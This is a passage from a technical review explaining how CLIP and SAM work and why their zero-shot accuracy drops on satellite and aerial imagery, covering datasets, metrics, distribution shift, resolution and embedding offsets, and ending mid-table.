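# The domain gap between web photographs and satellite imagery in CLIP and SAM

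## How do CLIP and SAM work, and what does it mean to use them zero-shot?

CLIP and SAM are two families of general-purpose computer-vision models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, which Meta released in 2023, traces the outline of an object that a user points at. Its third version, from November 2025, also accepts the object's name. Both families were trained mostly on ordinary photographs, but researchers now also use them on overhead imagery, which is images of the ground taken from satellites, aircraft or drones. Labelled examples of overhead imagery take a lot of effort to make, so a model that works without them would be very useful.

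Models tend to lose accuracy on images unlike those they were trained on, and this loss is the domain gap. For CLIP and SAM, the gap probably differs between tasks. Naming a scene, outlining an object at a known spot and finding every object of a named kind rely on different parts of the models, and one part can fail while another works well.

### CLIP: matching images with sentences

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training pushes the embeddings of a matching picture and sentence towards the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

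Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained eight versions of CLIP from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Five use a ResNet, an older convolutional design, as the image encoder. The other three use a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. These three, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, appear in nearly every later comparison. In their names, B and L stand for a base or large network, and the number is the side of a patch in pixels.

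The team first tried training a language model with 63 million parameters to predict each caption word by word. It learned to recognise everyday object classes three times slower than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing prediction with matching images to captions made the baseline another four times more efficient, so the team adopted matching as the training task.

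One training step takes a batch of $N$ image–text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of text $j$, both scaled to length 1, so that $u_i \cdot v_j$ is their cosine similarity. The contrastive loss is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

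Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The left fraction is the probability of picking the correct caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch, and the right one is the probability of picking the correct image for caption $i$. The loss falls as both probabilities approach 1. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared 32,768 correct pairings with more than a billion wrong ones. A network that gave every option equal probability would have a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,768.

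The factor $s$ controls how sharply the softmax separates close scores. The network learns it along with its other parameters, starting from about 14, and the team capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that. At 100, raising a cosine similarity by 0.01 multiplies its odds by 2.7.

This loss compares whole images with whole captions, so it contains no term for where anything is in the picture. Representing a visual detail that never helps tell one caption from another doesn't reduce the loss, even when the detail is obvious to a person.

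### Classifying with sentences instead of labelled images

A trained CLIP can sort images into classes without further training. The user writes one sentence per class, usually by putting the class name into a template such as "a satellite photo of a {class}". The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, and the image encoder does the same for the image. CLIP predicts the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding, and a softmax over the scaled similarities gives the class probabilities.

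Suppose the picture shows a river from above and there are three classes. The similarities in this table are made up, and $s$ is 100.

| Sentence | Cosine similarity | Scaled score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a satellite photo of a river | 0.26 | 26 | 0.72 |
| a satellite photo of a highway | 0.25 | 25 | 0.27 |
| a satellite photo of a forest | 0.22 | 22 | 0.01 |

CLIP correctly labels the picture "river". If the river similarity fell from 0.26 to 0.24 and the others stayed the same, the probability of "river" would drop to 0.26, that of "highway" would rise to 0.71, and the label would be wrong. The picture's embedding might still contain everything needed to tell rivers from highways, because a slightly larger angle between it and the embedding of the "river" sentence is enough to cause the error. The classifier also can't abstain. Its probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture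 shows, so it would label even a photograph of a cat as a river, a highway or a forest.

The wording of the sentence measurably affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet, the standard benchmark of everyday object photographs, has a separate class for each. Web captions are also seldom a single word, so a bare name is an unusual input for the text encoder. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet by using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name, and a further 3.5 points by averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates. For satellite datasets they used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}." because they found that specifying the type of image helped. Using many templates adds almost no computation at run time, because the averaged text embeddings can be stored and reused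 for every image.

The zero-shot classifier is mathematically a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. It can be compared with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled embeddings from the same frozen image encoder, without any sentences. Because both classifiers use the same image embeddings, the probe's accuracy is roughly a ceiling for what any choice of sentences could reach. Across 27 varied datasets, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was mostly 10 to 25 points below that ceiling. Some difference between the two is therefore normal for CLIP, even on photographs, and does not by itself indicate a domain gap.

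### SAM: an outline for every prompt

CLIP produces one embedding for a whole image and doesn't outline the objects in it. SAM, which Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Segment Anything*, returns a mask, the set of pixels that make up an object. The user indicates which object with a prompt, usually a point on the object or a box around it.

The image encoder, a large Vision Transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images, does most of SAM's computation. SAM rescales each image to 1,024 pixels on its longer side and pads it to a square. The encoder then produces a 64 by 64 grid of embeddings, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, so an object 16 pixels across after rescaling covers about one cell. The encoder runs once per image, however many prompts follow.

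A small prompt encoder converts the user's points and boxes into embeddings. It represents a point by an encoding of its position plus a learned embedding that marks it as foreground (part of the object) or background, and a box by two such embeddings, one for the top-left corner and one for the bottom-right. The mask decoder then combines the prompt and image in two layers, each of which passes information in both directions between the prompt embeddings and the image grid. The decoder enlarges the updated grid to 256 by 256 and compares every cell with a single output embedding to compute the probability that the cell belongs to the object. The prompt encoder and decoder together take about 50 milliseconds to run in a web browser.

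Points are ambiguous prompts, since a click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. A network with only one output would learn to blur the two together, so SAM returns three candidate masks for a single prompt. These tend to correspond to a whole object, a part and a subpart. Training updates the network using only the candidate with the lowest loss, which lets the three outputs specialise. An extra output predicts the quality of each candidate as its intersection over union (IoU) with the true mask, which is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. Software that needs a single mask usually takes the candidate with the highest predicted IoU. When there are several prompts, the ambiguity mostly disappears and SAM returns one mask.

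Training simulates a user correcting SAM's masks. It starts with a random point on the object or a slightly misplaced box, compares the resulting mask with the true one, and places the next point somewhere in the area that SAM got wrong. The initial prompt, eight such corrections and two rounds in which SAM only refines its own output make 11 rounds per mask. The mask loss combines focal loss, which gives extra weight to pixels that are hard to classify, with dice loss, which measures overlap, in a ratio of 20 to 1.

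Masks are much scarcer on the web than captions, so Kirillov and colleagues had to produce their own. Annotators first outlined objects by clicking, while an early version of SAM proposed the masks. This stage produced 4.3 million masks on 120,000 images, and regular retraining cut the time per mask from 34 seconds to 14. In the second stage, the software filled in high-confidence masks and annotators added the objects it had missed, which produced another 5.9 million masks. The last stage was fully automatic. The team prompted SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points on each of 11 million images, kept the masks that were confident and stable, and removed duplicates. The resulting dataset, SA-1B, contains 1.1 billion masks, all generated automatically. When professional annotators corrected the masks on 500 of the images, 94% of the automatic masks had an IoU above 0.9 with the corrected version.

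The annotators didn't record what the objects were, so SA-1B contains masks without class labels, and the released SAM neither names objects nor accepts text prompts. The paper tests text prompts by feeding CLIP embeddings into a specially trained variant, but only as a proof of concept. To segment all the ships in a harbour with SAM, a user needs a detector or a person to locate them first.

### SAM 2: video

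*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the same task to video. A user marks an object in one frame, and the model follows it through the others using a memory bank, which stores features and masks from recent frames and from frames with prompts. Since an object can leave the view or pass behind something, SAM 2 also predicts whether it is visible in the current frame. A new image encoder makes the model six times faster than SAM on single images. The training data included SA-V, a new video dataset with 35.5 million masks.

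On a single image, SAM 2's memory is empty, so it behaves like SAM but performs somewhat better. In later tests by Meta on 37 datasets, the mean IoU after one click was 58.5 for SAM and 66.4 for SAM 2. Like SAM, SAM 2 can't be prompted with the name of an object.

### SAM 3: finding things by name or by example

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) changed the task. The prompt is now a concept, and the model is supposed to return a mask for every instance of it in the image. A user can give the concept as a short noun phrase ("yellow school bus"), an exemplar box around one instance, or both. An exemplar box looks just like the original SAM's box prompt, but drawing one around a dog selects all the dogs in the image instead of only that one. A user can also label a box as negative to exclude something the model has wrongly included.

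SAM 3's image and text encoders are closely related to CLIP. They come from Meta's Perception Encoder, which was trained by contrastive matching on 5.4 billion image–text pairs before any training on masks. A fusion stage combines the prompt with the image features. Each of 200 learned queries then uses those features to output a box, a mask and a score for one possible region.

The score has two factors. Deciding whether an image contains any school bus at all calls for the whole scene, whereas drawing the edge of one bus calls for local detail, and Carion and colleagues argue that a single query does both jobs badly. They gave the recognition job to a separate output, the presence score, which estimates the probability that the concept occurs anywhere in the image. The queries only estimate whether their own region matches, on the assumption that it does occur:

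$$p(\text{region } i \text{ matches}) = p(\text{concept is in the image}) \times p(\text{region } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{concept is in the image})$$

Suppose an aerial photograph shows twelve storage tanks, and a query fits one of them with a score of 0.95. If the presence score is 0.9, the query's final score is about 0.86. If the presence score is 0.15, the final score drops to 0.14, and so do those of the queries on the other tanks, because they all share the same presence score. With the cut-off of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use in their main measure, SAM 3 would then detect none of the twelve tanks. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) documents this failure for concepts such as "transparent object". The part of SAM 3 that labels individual pixels responds to many of these concepts, but a low presence score can block every detection. A user who already knows that the object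 is there can avoid this by setting the presence score to 1.

The presence score gives a modest net gain on the developers' own benchmark. It improved the decision about whether a concept is in the image but made localisation slightly worse. Hard negatives, which are training phrases that are plausible for an image but wrong, improved that decision far more.

Names are the weaker prompt even on everyday photographs. On COCO, a standard collection of such photographs, SAM 3 reached a detection score of 58.8 with the class name and 76.8 with one exemplar box, counting only classes that were present. The exemplar gives away one correct object, which probably accounts for part of the lead. Still, any difference between names and boxes on overhead imagery has to be compared with this 18-point gap. Carion and colleagues list rare, fine-grained concepts in unfamiliar kinds of image as a weakness,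 with aircraft types and thermal imagery among the examples. They consider it inherently harder to carry names over to new domains than outlines.

### What counts as zero-shot

In older computer-vision research, zero-shot learning meant recognising categories that were absent from the training data. Radford and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean testing a model on a dataset it was not trained on, and most work on CLIP and SAM does the same. A model tested zero-shot on satellite images may therefore have been trained on other satellite images. CLIP very likely was, because its training data contained 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

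The term "zero-shot" also doesn't indicate how much help a model gets at test time. CLIP receives the complete list of possible classes. In the standard test of SAM, the software places a point at the centre of the true mask, so SAM has the location and only needs to find the outline. Sometimes evaluators also use the true mask to pick the best of SAM's three candidate masks, and score only that one. This changes the comparison with RITM, an earlier click-based method. The mask SAM ranked first scored higher than RITM's on 16 of 23 datasets, while the best of its three scored higher on all 23.

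With SAM 3, "zero-shot" covers an even wider range of setups. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) tested SAM 3 on overhead imagery with object names, exemplar boxes, and both. They call all these runs zero-shot because no weights changed, but they decline to compare the exemplar runs with other models' text-only results, since an exemplar box shows where one true object is and what it looks like. That seems right. "Zero-shot" means only that the model wasn't trained on the dataset's labelled images, so researchers also need to state the kind of prompt they used.

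### Scores

Accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring.

IoU is the overlap of two masks or boxes divided by their union, and mIoU is the mean IoU. In land-cover mapping, where every pixel gets a class, mIoU is the mean over classes. In the SAM papers it is the mean over individual objects, so the two kinds of mIoU are not comparable.

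Mean average precision (mAP) is average precision (AP) averaged over classes. To compute AP for one class, the evaluator sorts the detections from all images by confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the precision averaged over levels of recall. A detection is correct if its IoU with a true object reaches a threshold. The COCO convention, which Dabaja and Celik also follow, averages AP over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

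mAP penalizes small box errors more heavily on small objects. A 2-pixel sideways shift gives an IoU of 0.96 on an object 100 pixels square, but 0.67 on one 10 pixels square, which fails the stricter half of the thresholds. mAP also has no confidence cut-off, so a low presence score from SAM 3 doesn't remove any detections. It moves all the detections from that image below false alarms from other images in the ranking, which lowers AP even though the boxes are accurate.

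### Datasets

Six collections of overhead images recur in the literature. The first four serve for classification, DIOR for detection and iSAID for outlining.

- EuroSAT: Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, sorted 27,000 images from the Sentinel-2 satellites into 10 classes of land use and land cover.
- AID: Xia, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *AID*, gathered 10,000 scenes from Google Earth, in 30 types that run from airport to viaduct.
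- RESISC45: Cheng, Han and Lu (2017), in *Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*, assembled 31,500 images, 700 for each of 45 scene classes.
- fMoW: Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Map of the World*, collected over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries and labelled what buildings and land are used for, in 63 categories that include one for false detections.
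- DIOR: Li and colleagues (2019), in *Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, drew boxes around objects of 20 kinds; Dabaja and Celik give its size as 23,463 images and 192,472 objects.
- iSAID: *iSAID* (2019) supplies exact outlines for 655,451 objects of 15 kinds in 2,806 aerial images, which come from an older dataset, DOTA, that had only boxes.

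## How do satellite images differ from the photographs these models learned from?

Overhead images are rare on the web. *SkyScript* (Wang, Prabha and colleagues, 2023) found 726,000 of them in LAION-2B, an open collection of 2.3 billion web images with English captions. That is about one in 3,200. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, but at the same rate its 400 million image-text pairs would include about 126,000 overhead images.

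The team used CLIP to search for overhead images. They labelled 2,000 overhead images and 50,000 other images, computed the ViT-L/14 embedding of each, and trained a linear classifier on 90% of them to tell the two groups apart. The classifier was right 99.96% of the time on the remaining 10%, so they ran it on all of LAION-2B.

Even with that accuracy, the count could be far off because satellite images are so rare. The test covered about 5,200 images, so 99.96% means two mistakes. If one of them was an ordinary photograph that the classifier took for a satellite image, the false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 5,000. Over 2.3 billion images, that would make 460,000 false alarms, more than half of the 726,000. The true count could therefore be much lower. It is probably not much higher, because the classifier missed at most two of the roughly 200 overhead images in the test.

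A different search found far fewer satellite images, 28,572 according to *Enhancing Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models Through MLLM...* (2025). *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO* (2023) describes the method. The developers started from an existing satellite dataset, looked up its nearest neighbours in a collection of five billion web images, and kept those whose embeddings were close to that of the text "a satellite image". They called the result a prototype and expected the web collection to hold many more, so the count mostly reflects how narrow the search was.

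Wang and colleagues attribute the scarcity to ownership. Companies and space agencies hold most satellite images and distribute them through specialised services, many of which charge a fee. The images also usually come without text, whereas a photograph on a web page tends to have relevant words around it.

### Does rarity lower accuracy?

For concepts in general, it seems to. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in web training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. They searched the captions for each concept's name, ran an automatic tagger over the images, and counted the pairs in which both the caption and the image matched. Then they compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models trained on the same sets. If $f$ is the number of matching pairs, accuracy roughly followed

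$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Each additional $b$ points of accuracy therefore takes ten times as many examples. The trend held for a model trained on a collection of 200 million images minus the 50 million most similar to the test sets. It also held for models trained only on synthetic images and captions. The team also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, and CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

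The formula doesn't directly apply to overhead images, because Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts, and a river counts the same whether it was photographed from the bank or from orbit. Overhead images are 3,200 times rarer, or 3.5 powers of ten, but that doesn't imply a loss of $3.5b$ points. EuroSAT was one of their 17 classification datasets, and some of its class names, such as "river" and "forest", are common words on the web. CLIP has probably seen a huge number of rivers but very few from above. Any estimate of how much accuracy it loses because overhead views are rare is an inference. Measuring the loss would require training CLIP several times with different shares of overhead images.

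### Three kinds of shift

"Different from the training data" can mean several things. Adler, Brandstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning by Representation Fusion*, set out the standard definitions. Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its label. A domain is a probability distribution over pairs of the two, and it factorises in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

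- **Covariate shift** is a change in the images. $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A river from orbit is still a river to anyone who recognises it, but pictures like that are rare in the training data.
- **Prior shift** is a change in the classes. $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Storage tanks and quarries become common, while dogs and birthday cakes disappear.
- **Concept shift** is a change in how labels relate to images. $p(y \mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ stays the same. The same aerial picture of a suburb might have the caption "our new neighbourhood" on the web and the label "medium residential" in a dataset.

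Going from web photographs to satellite datasets involves all three shifts, a combination Adler and colleagues call a general domain shift. The distinction still matters because the shifts need different fixes. Covariate shift is a problem for the image encoder. With concept shift, the zero-shot classifier can fail even when the image encoder works perfectly, because the dataset's labels aren't the words people on the web would use for the picture.

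### The view from above

Papers on satellite imagery often explain CLIP's errors by listing what is unusual about the imagery. *Mind the Modality Gap* (Zavras, Michail and colleagues, 2024) lists spatial resolution, atmospheric conditions and varying perspectives. *Beyond Templates* (Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues, 2026) lists overhead geometry, varying resolution and classes that describe whole scenes. All of these explanations are plausible, but listing them doesn't show how much each one contributes to the errors.

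Viewpoint affects how well models recognize everyday objects. In *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a linear probe on CLIP embeddings was 89.6% accurate on objects seen from typical angles, but 74.0% and 63.2% accurate on two kinds of unusual view. The probe used no text, so the loss was in the image features. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) describes a zero-shot test on 3D models of objects, each rendered from 144 angles. Accuracy averaged 23.8%, and the best angle for a class beat that class's average by 40.1 points. Picking the best of 144 angles exaggerates the difference somewhat, but it is still very large.

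None of these objects were buildings or fields, and an unusual view of a chair poses a different problem from a picture of a city. Drone images are more like satellite images. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 chat models that accept images on questions about vehicles in real drone photographs, and scores varied with the camera's height and pitch. In *AeroGround* (2026), where models have to combine an aerial image with a view from the ground, average accuracy was about the same with top-down images (35.3%) as with oblique ones (35.8%). The best model did better with top-down images (55.6% against 49.9%). A vertical view therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. Its effect probably depends on what the question requires, since the layout of a street is easier to see from above but a car's make is hard to identify from its roof.

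An experiment on cattle helps separate how difficult a view is from how unfamiliar it is. *MOO* (2026) trains one model at each of eight camera elevations to recognise individual animals in rendered images. Models trained at high elevations worked fairly well at lower ones, but models trained at low elevations did much worse at higher ones. Yet when models were tested at the elevation they were trained on, they did better at 40° and above than near the ground, so high views of cattle were easier for models that had trained on them. CLIP and SAM learned mostly from photographs taken near the ground, so using them on satellite images means moving from low views to high ones, the direction that worked worse for cattle. But recognising cattle is very different from identifying land cover, and it is only a guess that CLIP has the same asymmetry.

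### Rotation, weather and sensors

A photograph of a street has the sky at the top. An overhead image, as *Invariant Deep Compressible Covariance Pooling for Aerial Scene Categorization* (2020) points out, has no dominant up–down or left–right relationship, and turning it by 90° gives an equally valid image. A model that relies on which way is up might therefore perform worse on overhead images.

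The best itemised evidence comes from Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*. They applied twelve kinds of corruption to the AID scenes, at five levels of severity, and measured how accuracy changed. Two of the models they tested zero-shot, the one from *RemoteCLIP* (2023) and a similar one called GeoRSCLIP, were CLIP models trained further on satellite images. On clean images they scored 81.1% and 66.1% respectively. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

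| Corruption | RemoteCLIP | GeoRSCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Translation | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Cloud | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Haze | −1.0 | −3.8 |
| Data gaps | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| Brightness and contrast | −2.8 | −3.6 |
| Gaussian blur | −4.3 | −4.0 |
| Gaussian noise | −4.4 | −3.7 |
| Compression | −7.2 | −5.6 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | −10.2 | −7.2 |
| Change of scale | −12.7 | −13.5 |
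| Motion blur | −24.1 | −21.9 |

Rotation barely reduced accuracy. *Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) reports that models that learn RESISC45 classes from a handful of examples were also about as accurate when the test images were rotated by 90°. SATLAS, a satellite model without a text encoder, did lose 18 points to rotation in REOBench, but the lack of a fixed "up" in satellite images still looks like a weak explanation for errors in naming scenes.

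Simulated cloud and haze also did little damage, but a real cloud can hide the ground completely, and then no model can recover the scene. The large losses came from motion blur and changes of scale, which both affect fine detail.

Both models had already trained on satellite images, and the table has no results for the original CLIP. The table therefore measures how sensitive an adapted model is to worse or different overhead images, which isn't quite the same as how much performance a generic model loses when first used on them. The twelve corruptions also don't include shadows. Shadows could hurt by hiding part of a street, or help because a tower that looks like a dot from above may cast a tower-shaped shadow. Any claim that they help or hurt CLIP and SAM is therefore an assumption.

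### How small things get

An object's length in pixels is its length in metres divided by the ground sampling distance, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Wang and colleagues used public image collections ranging from 0.1 m per pixel, for aerial surveys of Switzerland and Spain, to 30 m, for the Landsat satellites. Sentinel-2, the source of EuroSAT's images, is at 10 m per pixel.

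The table shows how much ground one patch of CLIP's ViT-L/14 (14 pixels wide) and one cell of SAM's grid (16 pixels wide) each cover if the image is not resized.

| Ground sampling distance | Length of a 4.5 m car | Width of a CLIP patch | Width of a SAM cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 45 pixels | 1.4 m | 1.6 m |
| 0.3 m | 15 pixels | 4.2 m | 4.8 m |
| 1 m | 4.5 pixels | 14 m | 16 m |
| 10 m | 0.45 pixels | 140 m | 160 m |

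At 0.3 m per pixel, which is sharp for a satellite, a car takes up about one patch. At 10 m per pixel, it is less than half a pixel long, so no model can outline it.

The software resizes the image to fit the model's input. A EuroSAT tile is 64 pixels wide and shows 640 m of ground. The usual ViT-L/14 input is 224 pixels wide, so the tile is enlarged 3.5 times. The model divides it into a 16 by 16 grid of 14-pixel patches, each covering 4 original pixels, or 40 m. ViT-B/32 uses 32-pixel patches, so its grid is only 7 by 7 and each patch covers 91 m. Enlarging the tile adds no detail, so CLIP receives a smooth, blurry image of a kind people rarely post online.

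Large images, by contrast, have to be shrunk. A scene 600 pixels wide at 0.3 m per pixel shrinks to 224 pixels for CLIP, and a car in it shrinks from 15 pixels to under 6. SAM's input is larger, but an aerial image 4,096 pixels wide must still shrink by a factor of four to fit into 1,024 pixels. This leaves the same car less than 4 pixels long, about a quarter of the width of a cell. Cutting the image into 1,024-pixel tiles avoids this, but the encoder then has to run 16 times, and objects that cross the tile edges are split.

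Size also determines which words can apply to a picture. Wang and colleagues note that a 10 m image shows a coastline but not a power pole. They had people label 514 such terms with the coarsest resolution at which each is visible, then trained a classifier to predict that resolution from the term's CLIP text embedding. The classifier was correct only 53% of the time when choosing among five resolutions.

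The effect of scale on accuracy is well measured, although not for the original CLIP. Besides the 13-point losses on AID, Li and colleagues found that changing the scale was the most harmful of the twelve corruptions for two other satellite models, SatMAE and ScaleMAE, at detecting objects in DIOR. ScaleMAE's mAP fell from 70.2 to 53.1. *TDBench* (2025) varied only the height of virtual cameras, from 5 to 150 m above the same scenes in a driving simulator, and found that detection accuracy generally fell as the height increased.

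Overhead images can also be very crowded. iSAID averages 234 outlined objects per image, though DIOR averages only about 8. SAM's own training images have about 100 masks each, which suggests that a high object count isn't in itself a departure from its training data. The most crowded scenes tend to contain the smallest objects, such as cars in a car park, so comparing datasets can't separate the effect of crowding from that of object size. The harm from crowding alone is therefore mostly assumed.

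### Missing infrared and radar

CLIP and SAM accept only red, green and blue channels. Sentinel-2 records 13 bands, several of them in the infrared, where healthy plants reflect much more light than bare soil does. Radar satellites record no colours, but they work at night and through cloud. Zavras and colleagues count the restriction to three colours as a separate gap.

Missing bands differ from the other problems because the model never receives the information they carry. With an unfamiliar viewpoint, the information is in the picture but the model misuses it. Two crops that look equally green in visible light may be easy to tell apart in infrared, but even a perfect model of ordinary colour images would confuse them. How much the extra bands help depends on the task, and testing a model with them is the way to measure it.

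Training data for these bands is even scarcer. The collection in *Exploring the Potential of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training...* (2026) pairs 4.67 million overhead images with text. Of these, 4.32 million are ordinary colour images, 236,000 are radar, 72,000 multispectral (several bands) and 48,000 hyperspectral (many narrow bands).

### Words that don't fit the picture

Web captions are often poor descriptions. Udandarao and colleagues called an image-caption pair misaligned if they found no concept that appeared in both. By this definition, 5% of pairs were misaligned in LAION-400M and 36% in YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs. These figures cover all kinds of images. The rate might well be higher for overhead images, because people who post satellite pictures are likely to name the place or event and leave out the roads and roofs.

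Hand-written captions are better but scarce. *Enhancing Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models Through MLLM...* lists five collections of hand-captioned overhead images, which contain just under 50,000 images in total. Wang and colleagues generated captions by matching image coordinates to OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. This produced a new kind of mismatch, in which some captions described objects that were at the location but not visible in the image, because trees covered them or they were built after the satellite passed.

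The class names in the test datasets also cause problems. Many describe how land is used or how densely it is built up, which is a matter of degree. Dabaja and Celik cite "medium residential" and "dense residential" as a pair that requires fine distinctions. They also attribute CLIP's errors to overhead embeddings being "shifted in the latent space", away from the matching text, and cite earlier work. In principle, this claim can be checked by measuring the distances between embeddings.

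### How far apart are the embeddings?

Adler and colleagues measured the distance between miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and four specialised datasets. They passed the images through Inception v3, an older image classifier, and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the resulting features. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the mean features of the two datasets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ for their covariances, it is

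$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the average image of each dataset, and the second compares how the images spread around that average. *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (2022) covers the same four datasets with another measure, the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), which is the least total movement that turns one set of features into the other. These are its distances from ImageNet with a ResNet-101, next to the FIDs:

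| Dataset | FID | EMD |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 151.6 | 21.67 |
| CropDisease (photographs of leaves) | 257.6 | 21.88 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 294.1 | 22.25 |
| ChestX (X-rays) | 312.5 | 22.28 |

Satellite images were closer to everyday photographs than photographs of diseased leaves were, as measured by earth mover's distance (EMD). The difference is small with this network, but all nine networks compared put the two in the same order. EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, was usually less close than ordinary photographs of places, birds, cars and plants. With a ViT-B/16, it ranked second in closeness, behind only the photographs of places.

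This contradicts a common ranking in the field, which puts EuroSAT further away than the leaves because satellite images have no perspective. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) still repeats that ranking. The measurements suggest that content and colour matter more than perspective, but the networks were trained on ImageNet rather than image–text pairs, and EuroSAT, at 10 m per pixel, is only one kind of overhead image. Both distances also compare only $p(x)$, so they can't detect concept shift.

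The most direct evidence that overhead images differ from other images in CLIP's embedding space is the linear classifier that found the 726,000 images. It separated overhead images from the rest with only two errors in 5,200, so the two groups must occupy different regions. This difference isn't necessarily harmful, since a linear classifier can also separate cats from dogs, and CLIP classifies both correctly.

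A shared offset could do harm in a specific way, though. Suppose every overhead image has an embedding $m + d$, where $m$ is common to all of them and $d$ is particular to the image. Its score against the sentence embedding $t_c$ of class $c$ is then, up to a scale factor,

$$(m + d)\cdot t_c = m \cdot t_c + d \cdot t_c$$

The term $m \cdot t_c$ is the same for every image in the dataset, so it doesn't help identify the correct class. It does raise the score of any class whose description resembles overhead images in general, so the model tends to assign images of other classes to it. Baltzi and colleagues removed most of this term by subtracting each dataset's mean image embedding before comparing images with text, and zero-shot accuracy improved consistently across 12 overhead datasets. The correction needs a batch of images from the dataset but no labels. Because all 12 datasets were overhead,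 the result doesn't establish that the overhead view causes the offset. CLIP's embeddings of ordinary photographs may share a similar component, and subtracting it might help there too.

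## How accurate is CLIP on satellite scenes without further training?

CLIP's ViT-L/14 correctly names about two in three satellite scenes without further training, averaged over 12 datasets. Its scores range from 40% on one dataset to 86% on another, and the scores that different papers report for the same model on the same dataset can differ by 21 percentage points. Class names seem to explain much of both differences.

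### The first measurements

In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP without further training on two satellite datasets, and its ViT-L/14 version scored 59.9% on EuroSAT and 71.6% on RESISC45. They called zero-shot CLIP "quite weak" on satellite images, as well as on tumour detection and counting objects, and noted that people without special training classify satellite images reliably. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings beat zero-shot CLIP on EuroSAT with one labelled image per class, ten in all, but needed 16 per class to match it on ImageNet.

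The same model scored 75.3% on ImageNet, 15 points higher than on EuroSAT and 4 points higher than on RESISC45. These gaps don't measure the effect of satellite imagery alone, because accuracy also depends on how finely a dataset divides its classes. A model that always tells farmland from buildings, but can't tell annual crops, permanent crops and pasture apart, would score 100% if the labels were "farmland" and "buildings". If the labels were "buildings" and the three kinds of farmland, all equally common, it would score 50% on the same images.

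The number of classes also affects how often a guess is right. With $K$ equally common classes, random guessing has an accuracy of $1/K$, and an accuracy $a$ can be rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

$$a' = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

This rescaling lowers the score on EuroSAT, which has 10 classes, from 0.60 to 0.55 and barely changes the scores on RESISC45 or ImageNet. It ignores how similar the classes are, so the differences between rescaled scores still aren't meaningful.

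It is better to compare CLIP with a supervised classifier on the same labels. Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each dataset's labelled images, using features from ResNet-101, an older network trained on ImageNet. The table compares these classifiers with CLIP's ViT-L/14, used zero-shot, on six of their 27 datasets.

| Dataset | Content | CLIP, zero-shot | ResNet-101, supervised | Difference |
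|---|---|---|---|---|
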